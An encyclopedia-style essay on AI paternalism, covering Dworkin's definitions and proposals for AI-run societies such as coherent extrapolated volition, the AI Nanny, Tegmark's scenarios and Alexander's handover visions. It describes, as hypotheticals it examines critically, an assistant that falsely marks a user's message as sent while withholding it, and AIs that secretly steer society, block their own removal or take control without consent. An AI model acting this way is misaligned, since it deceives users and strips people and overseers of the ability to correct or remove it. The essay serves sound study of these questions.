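# Should AI manage human societies for people's own good? Paternalism, conflict and human flourishing

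## What it means to manage people for their own good

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Governments practise it when they require drivers to wear seat belts, and doctors do when they keep a grim diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have argued about it since at least the nineteenth century, nearly always with a human ruler, doctor or parent in mind. Some writers now propose that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should govern whole societies, settle their conflicts or shape their social life, because it would know better than people do what makes a human life go well. Opponents reply that AI should not run anyone's life even if it did know better. Others take positions in between, in which AI gives people what they want or only protects their freedom.

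In late 2026, AI developers are arguing about this in public. In November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside the AI company Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of his views the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, pointed out that the dispute conflates whether machines should govern people with whether they should do more of people's work unaided. Only the first question concerns paternalism. Rule by AI does have defenders. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and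 Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found on moving to San Francisco that many people there consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

Existing AI systems could already create milder forms of this problem. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. They want developers to build systems that actively help people flourish, or live lives that go well as a whole. But they warn that this programme "risks morphing into paternalism" if a system pushes its users towards a narrow set of values and passes this off as kindness.

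### Dworkin's three conditions

Much of the modern literature starts from definitions by the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin. Writing in 1972, Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, described it roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. His later entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is more exact. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or failing to do, Z when:

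1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy (autonomy being the capacity to direct one's life by one's own reasons and choices);
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

A seat-belt law interferes with liberty, since a driver who leaves the belt off faces a fine, and it binds drivers who never agreed to it. The usual reason for it is the driver's own safety, so Dworkin put seat belts among his "pure" cases, where the people restricted are the same people who stand to benefit. The word "only" in the third condition is hard to apply, though, because legislatures seldom have a single reason for a law. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense, reasoning that Dworkin found dubious. Still, a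 legislator who voted for seat belts purely to save hospitals money would not be acting paternalistically, even though the driver would pay the same fine.

Suppose an AI assistant handles a woman's messages. One evening she writes her brother a furious note about their mother's will. The assistant marks the note as sent but does not deliver it, because its developers built it to keep families from quarrelling. The assistant has not forced anyone to do anything, so it is doubtful that the case fits the 1972 wording, which refers to "liberty of action". The later wording covers it, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, as clear examples of interference. A philosophy paper, *Internal and External Paternalism*, also widens the first condition to include interference with a person's decision-making. The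 case meets that condition, because the brother goes on dealing with his sister without knowing what she thinks of him, and she thinks his silence is his response to the note.

She also has not consented. She does not know there is anything to refuse, and Dworkin's second condition explicitly covers people who are unaware of what someone is doing to them. The third condition is harder to apply to a machine because it concerns belief and motive. A workable approach is to consider why the developers or owners set the machine to act. Withholding the note is paternalism if they wanted to spare the brother and sister a rift, but self-interested interference if they wanted to keep two customers on the platform.

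If the woman had switched on a setting that holds angry messages until morning, the assistant would be doing what she asked and would not be acting paternalistically. Laukkonen and colleagues make this distinction between "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their deeper goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. The distinction leaves open how much consent a box ticked three years ago represents.

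### Soft and hard, means and ends

People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much is justified. The standard illustration is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge who cannot understand the shouted warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the soft position as the view that interference can be justifiable only if the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. A soft version of the message assistant would stop a note that its author wrote while drunk and after misreading her brother's last text. It would point out the misreading and then do as she said. A hard version would block the note even after she had slept on it.

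Paternalists also differ over whether they may correct only a person's choice of means or his ends as well. Dworkin calls these positions weak and strong paternalism, but "means" and "ends" are clearer terms because weak and strong are easy to confuse with soft and hard. Someone who cares more about safety than convenience but leaves his seat belt off has chosen a poor means to his own end, so forcing him to buckle up is paternalism about means. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in her hair to a lower risk of injury overrides her ends. Dworkin also gives the example of a man who jumps out of a window. If he jumps because he thinks he will float to the ground, we may restrain him, since he is mistaken about a fact. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, any mistake he has made is about value, and a paternalist who corrects only means has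 to let him jump.

This matters for AI because the case for machine management usually rests on superior knowledge. Suppose a system could predict that the note about the will would leave the brother and sister not speaking for ten years. That prediction would nearly settle the matter if she wanted peace in the family above everything else, but it would settle very little if she would rather have the truth known and accept the silence. Anyone who thinks the system should stop her even then assumes that it knows what is worth wanting, and skill at prediction is not evidence of that.

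### Protecting people from one another

In 1859 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good, physical or moral. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Mill exempted children and people who need others to look after them. He also exempted whole peoples whom he thought not yet capable of improving through free discussion, and he was prepared to accept a despot for them. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine would be to humans as parents are to children is in effect asking to extend that second exemption to everybody.

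The principle separates two things that a peacekeeping machine might do. If it locks a door against a man who is coming to beat his neighbour, it restricts the attacker to protect the neighbour, which is not paternalism. If it cuts off a phone call between two brothers because it judges that quarrelling is bad for them, it acts paternalistically towards both, since both consented to the argument. Dworkin's list of paternalist measures includes laws against duelling and the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to a charge of assault. The assault rule restrains the aggressor to protect a willing victim, which Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism because it limits the freedom of people besides those it benefits. He argues that such cases are distinctive because the harm requires the victim's cooperation, so the person restrained can fairly say that no one is complaining.

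Real quarrels are often more complicated. The brothers may be frightening a child in the next room, in which case there is a third party to protect. Or one brother may keep arguing because he is afraid to hang up.

Some compulsion looks paternalist but isn't, and much peacekeeping might be of this kind. Dworkin's example is a law limiting the working week to forty hours. Every worker may want shorter hours, but each gains by working longer as long as the others keep to the limit. A law that binds them all carries out their own judgement. Similarly, two feuding families may both want peace, although neither will disarm first. An AI that enforced a ceasefire would be giving them something they already wanted.

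Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill for ruling out paternalism. The first is the factual claim that people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care about them more, so outsiders who interfere will mostly do it badly. Dworkin replies that this supports only a presumption against paternalism, since in some cases (he mentions heroin and seat belts) compulsion may well do less harm than leaving people alone. The second argument is that being able to choose is good in itself, however foolish the choice. A machine that understood a person better than she understood herself would badly weaken the first argument but not the second.

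### Disagreement, dispute and violence

"Conflict" is too broad a term here, so it helps to distinguish disagreement, dispute and violence. People disagree when they hold beliefs or values that cannot both be right, or want things they cannot both have. They have a dispute when one of them makes a claim on the other, who rejects it. Violence is the use or threat of physical force. For example, two neighbours disagree if he thinks her hedge is an eyesore and she does not. They have a dispute once he demands that she cut it down and she refuses. The dispute becomes violent if he threatens her with the shears.

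A disagreement need not lead to a dispute, nor a dispute to violence, and plenty of violence (a street robbery, say) has no disagreement behind it. The harm principle also treats the three differently. Preventing violence usually counts as protecting somebody. Settling a dispute may be a service that one or both parties have asked for. Removing a disagreement for the good of the people who disagree means changing what they think, which is very hard to describe as protection. So to assess a claim that some system "reduces conflict", we need to know which of the three it reduced and whether the people involved wanted that.

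### Five degrees of machine involvement

A machine can take a larger or smaller part in people's affairs. Five degrees are worth separating.

1. Informing. The machine tells people something and leaves the choice to them, as when a loan app shows the true interest rate before the borrower signs.
2. Nudging. It arranges a choice so that people are likelier to go one way, and closes off nothing. Payroll software might enrol new staff in a pension unless they opt out.
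3. Mediating. It helps people in conflict to find terms, which they then accept or refuse. Amodei has this in mind when, in the post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he favours AI that helps citizens find common ground while humans go on making the political decisions.
4. Deciding. The machine's output binds people whether they like it or not. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, considers a robot judge that sentences criminals.
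5. Reshaping what people want. The machine changes the wants or feelings themselves. Tasioulas mentions a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply; a machine that ran such a scheme could leave people content with whatever it gave them.

The borders of paternalism are not sharp. Dworkin did not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalist, since they only supply facts that a rational buyer would want. Yet the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who together brought nudging into public policy, call their approach "libertarian paternalism", because it removes no options and steers people only towards goals they already have. Sunstein counts reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as nudges. Many nudges are not paternalist by Dworkin's three conditions. A warning label, for example, takes away nobody's liberty or autonomy. Hidden nudges are more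 troubling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an experiment in which a painting of a pair of eyes above an office coffee pot raised the amount people paid. Most of the workers questioned had either not noticed the painting or not connected it with paying. But concealment may often be unnecessary. The same entry cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well after patients learned that someone had chosen it for its effect.

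A machine that helps officials decide can also end up making the decisions without any formal change. If an official approves everything the machine recommends, the official still holds the office, but the machine's output determines the outcome. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. The objection to a given degree of handoff also depends on the kind of decision. Tasioulas thinks it hardly matters whether a person or a machine diagnoses a cancer, so long as the diagnosis is accurate. But he argues that something would be lost if a machine issued a criminal sentence, even one less biased than a human's, because the rule of law depends partly on reciprocity between fellow citizens.

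One ordinary check on paternalism is to ask people afterwards whether they mind. Reshaping undermines this check, while the other four mostly do not. People on the happiness drug will not mind, but the drug causes their contentment, so it cannot count for much as approval.

Whether the drug has done them any good depends on what a good life is, and philosophers divide the answers into three families. On the pleasure view, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more enjoyment than suffering. On the desire view, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want if she were better informed. On the objective-list view, some things, such as friendship, understanding and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The list may include making one's own decisions, and if it does, a manager who provides the other goods by taking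 decisions away from people also deprives them of something good.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No AI runs a society, so all the evidence on the question is indirect. Even a sympathetic essay like Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* concedes that the topic is speculative. Argument can show what follows from a premise and whether two positions are consistent, but not how people would behave under such a government. Experiments can show that one thing caused another, but only among the people who took part and for as long as the experiment ran, which is usually not long. Observing AI products in use, or people whom others have governed for their own good, can cover years and whole populations, but makes it much harder to tell causes apart. Surveys record what people say they would accept, which is partly a guess because none of them has lived under this form of rule.

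## Proposals for AI-run societies: paternalist, benevolent and liberal

Proposals to put an AI in charge of a society differ most in the AI's purpose. A paternalist AI would act on its own view of what people need. A benevolent AI would try to give people what they want, or what they would want on reflection. A liberal AI would protect rights and provide public services, and leave people to choose their own aims.

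All three accounts assume that humans still exist and that their interests come first. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander distinguished such views, which he calls handoverism, from successionism, and Parekh (2026) summarizes the distinction in *AI*. Successionism is the view that AIs should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverism is the view that putting aligned AIs (ones that reliably pursue the goals people meant them to have) in positions of control may be the best way to serve human interests. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" more narrowly, for giving an all-powerful AI the final say over the direction of the species. A robot army built to defend elections would be a handover in Alexander's sense but probably not in Williams's. Many people want no AI government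 at all, including Dario Amodei, who likens it to autocracy in his full statement in *Being Against Handoverism*.

Four questions help to sort the proposals:

1. Who defines what is good for people?
2. Does the machine need their consent, and can they take it back?
3. May it change what people want, or only their circumstances?
4. What does it do about a conflict that harms nobody outside it?

Hardly anyone objects to a machine that stops a massacre, so the answers to the last question tend to be the most revealing.

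### Two towns and a river

Two hypothetical towns, Harle upstream and Sund downstream, share a river. In August it carries 100 units of water a day, but Harle wants 70 for its orchards and Sund wants 60. Sund also holds a grievance from 1961, when Harle's council opened a sluice without warning and flooded Sund's cemetery. Nobody from Harle has ever apologised. Sund's children learn the story at school, and the towns play a football match every summer, mostly so they can shout about it. The conflict harms nobody outside the valley.

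A paternalist machine begins with a view of what people need. Suppose it ranks peace between neighbours near the top. It gives Harle 54 units and Sund 46, in proportion to what they asked for, and enforces the split. It also tries to end the grievance, because it considers resentment bad for the people who feel it. It might cancel the match, merge the schools or drop the flood from the syllabus. If both councils object, it notes that they are upset and continues. A more drastic version would change people's feelings directly, until nobody in Sund minded about the cemetery.

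A benevolent machine would ask what the two towns want, but it could not supply the 130 units they request from a river that carries 100. Some of that demand may rest on a mistake. Suppose Harle's growers do not realise that drip irrigation would keep the same trees alive on 50 units, and would ask for only 50 if they knew. The shortfall would then drop from 30 units to 10 without anyone giving up anything they care about. Someone would still have to go without the last 10, and the machine would need a rule for deciding who. A machine that serves present wishes would also relay Sund's demand for an apology and not interfere with the match. One that serves reflective wishes might predict that most people in Sund would drop the grudge after a few years' thought, and would then have to weigh that prediction against what they are saying now.

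A liberal AI decides how much water each town has a right to, reads the meters and punishes anyone who tampers with the sluice. It might build a storage pond if the towns vote to pay for one. It doesn't try to end Sund's hatred of Harle, even if that lasts another sixty years, but it keeps the water running. Liberals would still disagree about the water, since some would say that Harle owns whatever crosses its land and others that nobody can own a river.

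### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the most detailed benevolent proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at, assuming its programmers had solved the technical problem of giving it a chosen aim. He distrusted any list of moral principles that programmers might write, including his own, so he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want.

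The basic idea comes from a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To compute a volition, the AI would take a model of the person's mind, add what the AI itself knows, and predict what the person would then choose. It would do this for all living humans and look for agreement. Yudkowsky's definition has eight clauses, which amount to instructions:

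1. "Knew more." Correct factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes.
2. "Thought faster." Predict what the person would conclude with more time or more brainpower. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. "Were more the people we wished we were." Give weight to the person's wish to be better. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
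4. "Had grown up farther together." Model people as they would develop in each other's company, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.
5. "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges." If people's later choices are unpredictable, keep the options open and wait for them to choose.
6. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere." Act where many volitions agree and few strongly oppose them.
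7. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated." Ignore any desire that the person would want the AI to ignore.
8. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted." Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself if that is what the extrapolated people would choose.

Yudkowsky also describes three ways for a prediction to go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when you may or may not want a banana tomorrow and nothing about you today determines which. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would agree as soon as someone explained it, at medium distance you would need a long education first, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

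Yudkowsky would weigh preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also makes it easier for the AI to forbid something than to command it. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole calculation turned out too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

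Two days after drafting these rules, he demoted the ones about broad agreement, because strictly requiring it would make it hard to replace a bad starting procedure with a better one. He came to see them as suited to a society that people might later choose to live in. He kept the idea of a first step in which the AI asks what humanity would want. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He guessed that people would choose a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, with no attempt to optimise individual lives.

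He was hopeful about feuds like the one between Harle and Sund. He argued that hateful wishes cancel out, as between Israelis and Palestinians or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. In the valley, any wish in Sund to see Harle suffer conflicts with Harle's wish not to suffer, whereas a wish for everyone to have enough water meets little opposition. This may well be right about hatred, but it applies less to Sund's demand for an apology, which is not hatred and would require very little of Harle.

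Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, explains what the AI should do when people's wishes conflict. It should act where nearly everyone would want the same thing, such as protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, and leave alone matters on which people would go on disagreeing, such as pizza toppings. When the AI can serve only one of two people, Arbital suggests finding an option that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and deciding who wins with something like a coin toss. The AI could allocate the last 10 units of water this way. Arbital recommends the scheme only for a second advanced AI, after a first one with a limited task has dealt with the immediate dangers.

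Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that any person has a coherent extrapolated volition, because each of us is a coalition of wills that struggle for control. He thinks the struggle is often productive, and that a permanent peace would leave some permanently on the losing side. The pizza rule partly answers the first point, since the AI would act only on the consistent part of what people want, and even thoroughly inconsistent people can agree that they do not want to die, but the rule does not protect the losers. Yudkowsky himself calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He declined to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world.

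Nobody alive consents to the scheme beforehand, but Yudkowsky offers two substitutes for consent. First, the extrapolated people can vote the scheme down, in which case the AI replaces itself or shuts down in an orderly way. Second, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or switches the AI off, but cannot steer it. Yudkowsky also considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish, which would come closer to individual consent. He rejected this as a starting point because an individual procedure could not change the rules that everybody shares, whereas a collective one could still decide to let everyone go their own way.

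### Nannies, dictators and mothers

Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is only partly paternalist, despite its name. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) asked whether such a machine might be humanity's best route to a Singularity that reflects human values. The Singularity is the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow. His 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a machine with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would delay the Singularity forever, or until people understood how to bring it about safely.

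In *Nanny AI*, TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg describe a machine somewhat smarter than a human, with a worldwide surveillance network and control over humanity's robots. To limit its power, the machine would take account of humanity's extrapolated desires, reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, and give up control to another AI at a time fixed in advance. Until then, it would block any technology that could hinder it.

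Much of this protects third parties and so is not paternalism. A ban would be paternalistic, though, if the technology's risks fell only on people who understood them and wanted to go ahead. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* reads more into the proposal, arguing that Goertzel expects machines to know better than we do what is best for us, and that individual liberty loses its meaning as a result. The proposal's list of parts is more modest, since it lets people correct the machine's interpretation of its goals. But being able to correct the machine doesn't mean being able to remove it, and a ban on any technology that could hinder it would make early removal very hard. A practical objection, which *Nanny AI* attributes to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, is that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems it was supposed to give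 us time to solve.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives purer examples in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence. Tegmark presents the scenarios for people to think about and does not recommend all twelve.

Under the "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Everyone knows this, and most people think it is a good thing. But even if nine people in ten approve of the rules, the AI governs the tenth without consent. Approval today also doesn't show whether anyone could remove the AI later.

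The "protector god" is close to omniscient and omnipotent. It maximises human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In Harle and Sund, it would make rain fall in August and an insulting letter from one mayor to the other go astray, and both would look like chance. The rain takes away nobody's liberty, but the lost letter is like the message that the AI assistant failed to deliver in the case of the brother and sister, except that here such interventions affect a whole society. People lose some control while still feeling in control, and they cannot refuse an arrangement they do not know about.

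Tegmark's "zookeeper" is an omnipotent AI that keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. It is a paternalist only if it keeps them because it believes, mistakenly, that captivity is good for them. If it keeps them out of curiosity, it is not a paternalist, even if it feeds them well. His "gatekeeper" is closer to Goertzel's nanny. It interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence, but technological progress stalls permanently as a result.

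Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did foundational work on neural networks, has proposed a different kind of safeguard. Rafizadeh reports that Hinton suggests building "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it cares about people's well-being as a mother cares about her child's, even though the child is far less capable. The proposal is mainly about motive, a reason a very powerful machine might refrain from hurting us, and doesn't specify what the machine would do when we disagreed with it.

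The maternal model appears paternalist, since mothers often overrule small children for good reasons. The New Atlantis shows that difficulties arise even when a child asks a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. The robot has to weigh the request against the sugar, the child's mood, whether he has had dinner, and how much force to use if he helps himself. More intelligence would help it judge the nutrition, but would not settle how much the child's pleasure or independence is worth. Good mothers also aim to make themselves unnecessary as their children grow up and stop needing permission, but people would presumably never catch up with a superintelligence. The model therefore needs another way to determine when the AI should give up control, and caring more about people does not provide one.

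### Machines that leave people to their own aims

*The ASI Leviathan*, an essay from a Christian transhumanist blog, makes a more political proposal. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and *Leviathan* is Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book, which argued that people should give up some freedom to a sovereign in return for safety.) Most of the design is liberal, although the essay opens by declaring that ASI "must rule to shepherd human flourishing", which sounds as paternalist as anything in Tegmark.

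The proposal starts with five human needs and assigns a layer of government to each: security, freedom, fairness, belonging and openness to change. A security core prevents wars and pandemics. A liberty layer leaves people free to create, worship and dissent, and the AI intervenes only to prevent harm. A fairness layer provides education and healthcare, and tolerates inequality only where it helps the worst off. A belonging layer preserves families, communities and traditions. An openness shell keeps every institution open to criticism and reform.

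*The ASI Leviathan* argues that war would end because the machine would make it unprofitable, by punishing aggression swiftly and rewarding cooperation. The machine would centralise justice while local communities kept their autonomy, and the paper insists that it would not suppress differences. This would probably work on the water dispute, in which each town wants something measurable. It looks weaker against the grievance. Someone in Sund who would gladly pay a fine to see Harle's orchards under water is not after a profit, so making aggression unprofitable may not stop him, though the machine could still guard the sluice.

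The essay does not describe a way for people to accept or dismiss the Leviathan. It focuses instead on keeping the machine from becoming a despot, mainly by making it a provisional steward that is open to correction. The layers can also conflict. A tradition that holds a community together may treat some of its members unfairly, and the essay gives fairness priority by respecting cultural practices only "within the framework of justice". That is reasonable, but the designers made this choice before anyone in the community had a say.

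Two of Tegmark's scenarios go further, because the AI in them does not obviously govern anybody. In the "libertarian utopia", property rights allow humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences to live together peacefully. In the "egalitarian utopia", people abolish property and receive a guaranteed income. Conn's one-sentence description of this scenario mentions humans, cyborgs and uploads, but no superintelligence.

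Both scenarios leave the goals of life to individuals, and neither would interfere with the football match. They would handle the river differently. Under property rights, whoever owned the water could sell it, and if Harle were rich enough, it could buy all of it. Sund would then be short of water even though no one had violated its rights. Without property, no one could buy up the river, but it would still supply only 100 units a day in August. A guaranteed income would not increase that supply, so somebody would have to decide who got the water.

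### Alexander's five visions

Alexander arranged his proposals from weakest to strongest. Parekh lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Roughly speaking, AI takes over more of government with each step along the list.

"Kemalist AI" leaves elected humans in office. Alexander observes that a would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, who may refuse to obey. Once machines can replace both, that protection disappears, and any person or committee that commands the robot army can seize power. He therefore wants the robot soldiers to be loyal to democracy. The name recalls Turkey's army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. This is a liberal proposal that gives AI a narrow role, with no policy on Harle and Sund. But much depends on the soldiers' idea of democracy, because nobody could overrule them.

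The scenario in "President Claude" (named after Anthropic's AI) requires a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for office. Alexander imagines a candidate that cannot lie, wants only to serve the public and has policies closer to the voter's own than any human rival does. People would give their consent as they do now, by voting. Like human presidents, the AI would sometimes follow public opinion and sometimes its own "conscience", and in the second case its government could become paternalistic. The voters' protection is that they can choose somebody else at the next election, provided that one is held.

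In the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI delegate on their political views, perhaps by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. The delegate votes as its owner would if they had more intelligence, better information and thousands of hours to spend negotiating. The proposal repeats several of Yudkowsky's clauses, since each delegate in effect knows more and thinks faster than its owner. The main difference is that owners can override their delegates by voting directly whenever they want. If a delegate from Sund agrees to forget the cemetery in exchange for 10 units of water, the person it represents can reject the deal.

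Night Watchman shares its name with the political philosophers' term for a state that only protects people against force, theft and fraud. An AI state of that sort would be the strictest of the liberal proposals. It would guard the sluice and enforce contracts, but it would not run the schools in either town.

The fifth vision is "God". As Teslo quotes it, once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they should prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo takes this to be the version Alexander favours, and asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, since the person who types the prompt can't consent for everyone else. Alexander defends handover in general by arguing that a state is a service provider and services can be automated. That argument fits the weaker visions better than this one, because customers normally tell a service provider what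 to provide.

### The proposals side by side

The table gives the answers to the four questions. A dash means that the proposal, as described above, leaves the matter open.

| Proposal | Who defines the good | Consent and withdrawal | Wants or circumstances | Conflict that harms no outsider | Nearest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity, as it would judge on reflection | No prior consent; extrapolated people can end it | Whatever extrapolated people would choose | Acts only where extrapolated wishes agree | Benevolent |
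| AI Nanny | Preset goals, open to human reinterpretation | Fixed term; early exit unlikely | Mainly circumstances | — | Paternalist in part |
| Benevolent dictator | The AI | Most people approve; withdrawal unclear | — | Strict rules | Paternalist |
| Protector god | The AI, which aims at happiness | None, since the AI hides | Circumstances, plus a feeling of control | Secret intervention, if it raises happiness | Paternalist |
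| Zookeeper | The AI | None | Circumstances | — | Paternalist only if it means well |
| Libertarian utopia | Each individual | Through property rights | — | Left to the parties | Liberal |
| Egalitarian utopia | Each individual | — | — | Left to the parties | Liberal |
| Maternal instincts | Unclear | Unclear; a small child's consent is not decisive | — | — | Paternalist |
| ASI Leviathan | A list of five needs, with individual choice inside it | Criticism and reform; no exit described | Circumstances | Left alone unless it causes harm | Liberal, with a paternalist aim |
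| Kemalist AI | Voters and human officials | Elections | Circumstances | Left to human law | Liberal |
| President Claude | Voters, and partly the AI | Elections | — | — | Mixed |
| Parliament of Angels | Citizens, through AI delegates | Each citizen can override | — | Delegates negotiate | Benevolent |
| Night Watchman | — | — | — | — | Liberal, to judge by the name |
| God | The AI | Before the handover, if at all | Either | As the AI sees fit | Paternalist, or benevolent if it defers to people's wishes |

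The proposals do worst in the consent column. Only the Parliament of Angels clearly lets an individual refuse a particular decision, and only the proposals with elections let a majority remove its rulers in the ordinary way. The column on wants has gaps because most of these writers worry more about what a machine might stop people from doing than about what it might lead them to want.

### Where the labels blur

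Coherent extrapolated volition has a benevolent aim, since its standard of success is what people themselves would want. Yet it can override almost anything they want at present, and when it does that for Fred's own good, it is paternalistic. Yudkowsky thought a human friend helping Fred should never go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him.

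But he did not extend the rule to a superintelligence. If Fred insisted on a wish that would destroy him, Yudkowsky thought, understandably, that granting it would be much like murder. But if the machine refuses, Fred loses his main way of checking whether it is serving his volition or its own opinion. He can open the other box to see whether the diamond is there, but he has to take the machine's word that he would agree with it after fifty years of growing up. When a machine extrapolates far beyond people's present wishes, a benevolent one and a paternalist one could do exactly the same thing and give the same explanation, and the people of Sund could not tell which kind they had.

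Alexander's fifth vision is ambiguous in the opposite direction. It sounds paternalist because the prompt leaves everything to the machine. But if "aligned" means that the machine cares about what people want, it might choose to ask them. How to classify the vision therefore depends on what the builders mean by "aligned", which Alexander's prompt doesn't define.

Children are a problem for every account. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old may have no wish to become a human adult, so a machine that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something else. He would rather let the majority overrule the infant. A liberal state has the same problem when it makes children go to school. An account that allows infants to be overruled needs a criterion for who else can be treated this way, because a superintelligence might see little difference between adult humans and six-year-olds.

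The line between changing people's wants and changing their circumstances is also unclear. Suppose a liberal machine merges the two towns' schools because one building is cheaper to heat. Twenty years later, children from Harle and Sund have married each other, and nobody under forty cares about the cemetery. The machine changed only the towns' circumstances, but this changed what people wanted. A paternalist machine might have merged the schools for that purpose.

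## Theories and thought experiments about a good human life

Whether the people of Sund are better off after forgetting the cemetery depends on what makes a human life go well. A machine built to promote human good would behave very differently depending on which theory of a good life its designers gave it.

Tomas, a hypothetical retired teacher in Sund, has spent eleven years writing a history of the 1961 flood. The work makes him anxious and short with his wife, and the book is not very good. An AI managing his society could leave him alone, find him better archives, write a better book in an afternoon, invent admiring readers for him, or secretly replace his interest in the flood with a taste for gardening.

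A theory of well-being covers which of these would benefit Tomas, but not whether anyone may impose that benefit on him. A philosopher can consistently think that gardening would be better for him and that the choice is still his. So for this comparison, we will assume that the machine has a single instruction, to make people's lives go as well as possible, and no separate duty to ask them first.

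### What each theory would let the machine do

On the pleasure view, or hedonism, everything else matters only through its effects on how we feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of a Nobel Prize, which on this view makes the winner's life better only because it causes, say, pleasure. A hedonist machine would switch Tomas to gardening if gardening made him happier. Or it might keep him writing and supply the fake readers, so long as he never found out. It would have to avoid anything that caused more distress than enjoyment, such as surveillance that people notice and hate, or cancelling a football match that both towns love, unless it could remove the distress too.

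On the standard version of the desire view, Tomas is better off if he actually gets what he wants, even if he never finds out. Fake readers do him no good, because he wants real ones. The machine should find him archives, and it should write the book for him only if he wants the book to exist more than he wants to have written it. Another version counts only well-informed desires, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Under that version, the machine may refuse a request that rests on a mistake. Neither version clearly rules out giving Tomas new desires and then satisfying them.

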